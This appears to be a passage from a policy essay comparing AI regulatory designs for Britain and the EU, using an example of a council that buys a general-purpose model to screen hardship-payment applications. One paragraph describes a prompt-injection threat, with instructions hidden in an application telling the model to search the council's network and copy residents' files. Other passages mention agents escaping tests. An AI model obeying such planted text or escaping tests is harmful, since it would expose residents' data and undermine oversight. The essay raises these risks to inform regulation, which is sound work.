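The European Union's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, and took effect six days before the old deadline. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Many countries had also been slow to set up their regulators.

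The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the delay has solved very little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects next year could instead object that the delay means the Act demands too little.

Putting both sets of rules in one law did not bring them into force together. Fear of extinction is not the obvious reason for the different timing. The frontier rules bind a small number of companies, and experts wrote a code of practice for them in about ten months, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of products in many industries. A British bill for both purposes would probably run into the same difficulty, so it would help to include some duties that need no technical standards, such as telling people when software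 has assessed them.

The single law did make it easier to respond to a new problem. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, the EU added its latest ban to the existing Act. The ban covers general chatbots as well as dedicated "nudification" apps, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has no adequate safeguards. Britain's promised ban on the apps might not cover general chatbots.

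A single law can also have more than one regulator. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities deal with most other systems and with the organisations that use them. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can refer the case to the Office, which then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

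### Tools that serve both aims

Officials would learn from incident reports about both an agent that escaped from a test and a fraud model that mistakenly stopped thousands of payments. Reporting works less well for bias, because each refusal looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when somebody compares groups.

Independent testers need much the same legal rights whatever they are testing for: access to the system, enough time, and freedom to publish what they find. Wendy Hall told the Business and Trade Committee in April that Britain could lead an industry in testing AI before release. She said companies can currently release anything, as if running "an experiment that we cannot undo". She pointed to a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which had already measured bias in the police's face-matching software. Testing skills are harder to share than legal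 rights, since someone who is good at attacking networks may know nothing about comparing error rates between ethnic groups.

Liability would also make developers more careful about both kinds of risk. A council could recover its losses from a developer that hid a bias, and a hospital could sue a developer whose AI agent broke into its network. Like fines, though, liability is little use against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

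Whistleblower protection needs the least adaptation. One clause could protect engineers who reveal that their employer concealed an AI agent's escape or a facial recognition system's poor results for black faces. Parliament would also have to name a body that understands AI to receive both kinds of report.

Other tools serve only one aim. Officials monitoring a benefits system for equality have to compare decisions by age, ethnicity and disability, which requires sensitive data about claimants. The EU's amendments let more developers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. That data would not help a regulator identify a dangerous training run, and the power to halt one would not help most claimants, whose problems may come from a simple program that took minutes to train.

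### A council buys a model

Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model to an English council. The council uses it to read applications for emergency hardship payments and recommend who should get one. The same model is very good at breaking into computer networks.

The council receives 5,000 applications a year, 500 of them from people writing in a second language. The model wrongly recommends refusing 40 of those 500 applicants (8%) and 90 of the other 4,500 (2%), so second-language writers are a tenth of the applicants but nearly a third of the people wronged. The developer would probably never discover this, because it has not seen the council's forms or decisions. The council has no way to test the model's hacking ability.

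Another danger depends on both the model and the council. An attacker could hide instructions in an application, telling the model to search the council's network and copy residents' files. A model that is skilled at hacking and has access to that network might do a great deal of damage.

| Design | Who checks for unfair refusals? | Who checks the hacking ability? | Who checks for attacks through an application? |
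|---|---|---|---|
| One AI bill with a single regulator | The council and developer, before the regulator approves the use | The developer, then the same regulator | The same regulator, with the council and developer |
| A narrow frontier law | The council, under existing equality law | The developer, then the frontier regulator | Mainly the council, under data protection law |
| Two linked regimes | The council, with the developer's test results, then the rights regulator | The developer, then the frontier regulator | Both regulators, with one in the lead |
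| Lord Holmes's bill | The council, under existing equality law | Possibly an accredited auditor | Mainly the council, under data protection law |

The narrow law would leave the council in much the same position as today. The Bridges judgment would still require it to consider equality, but it might have to do so without the developer's help. The information-sharing duty in *From Turing to Tomorrow* would help if it covered test results for different groups. If the model fell below the frontier threshold, the law also wouldn't require anyone to check its hacking ability.

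The single regulator would have the easiest time with the hidden instructions because it could examine the model and the council's network together. It could also weigh the consequences of ordering the council to switch off the model. Residents might wait longer for emergency money if this happened immediately, so the regulator might first give the council a week to bring in more staff.

The linked regimes could achieve the same result, but only if the law specified which regulator was in charge. If none was, Lord Holmes's Authority might notice the gap and tell ministers.

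The EU would treat the council's system as high-risk, but the relevant duties do not begin until December 2027. If the supplier had put the system on the market before then, and its design did not change significantly, the supplier and council would have until August 2030 to comply. If the model's developer built the whole system, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the council. If another software company built the system, the national authority would supervise both that company and the council, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

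### Would one regulator neglect half its job?

Britain once gave a single financial regulator two such missions. The Financial Services Authority had to protect customers from unfair treatment and keep banks from collapsing. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, it accepted that it had given too little priority to banks' soundness. Parliament split the work in 2013 between the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

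In that case everyday work crowded out attention to a rare catastrophe, which is the reverse of what campaigners against biased AI fear. It could easily happen again, because people who have lost a job or a payment complain every day, while nobody complains about an unreleased model. But after a frightening incident, ministers might push the regulator towards catastrophic risks, as they have pushed AISI towards security. Separate budgets and legal objectives would reduce both dangers, though a determined minister could still favour one objective over the other.

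A merger can also dilute expertise. From 2023 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, moved specialist inspectors into mixed teams. In a 2024 government review, Penny Dash found that the commission had lost expertise as a result. She also heard of a care home inspector who had never met a person with dementia. A single AI regulator would need to keep its hacking specialists and its discrimination specialists in separate teams, so it would resemble two regulators under shared management.

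That arrangement can still be worthwhile. In 2019 ministers proposed a new regulator for online harms, then gave the work to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms. Ofcom did not have to build a legal department and a complaints system from scratch, and the public had one fewer organisation to learn about.

### Would two regulators lose cases between them?

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that responsibility for building safety had become too complex and fragmented. One department handled building regulations, another construction products and a third the fire services. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator.

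Two AI regulators could fail the council's residents in a similar way. If hidden instructions caused a leak, the frontier regulator might call it a data protection problem, and the rights regulator might call it a defect in the model. Both arguments would be reasonable, but the model might still be reading applications while the regulators disagreed over who was responsible.

Voluntary co-ordination is unlikely to be enough. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority have shared a forum on digital regulation since 2020. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was not a founding member, and the human rights committee found in 2026 that there was still no single body co-ordinating AI regulation.

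The law can make regulators work together more reliably. When Parliament split financial regulation, it gave the two new authorities a duty to co-ordinate and allowed one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, to stop the other from acting in ways that might threaten financial stability. An AI law could include a similar rule for the most serious dangers. It could also require whichever regulator receives a case to keep it until the other accepts it. The EU's four-month limit is better than none, but four months is a long wait for somebody who needs a hardship payment.

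Linked regimes fit the council example best, because the developer and the council each know things that the other doesn't. Parliament could create both regimes in a single bill, so ministers wouldn't have to choose between them if they had time for only one bill. But a dispute over one regime could delay the other, as happened when Peter Kyle put AI safety and copyright together.
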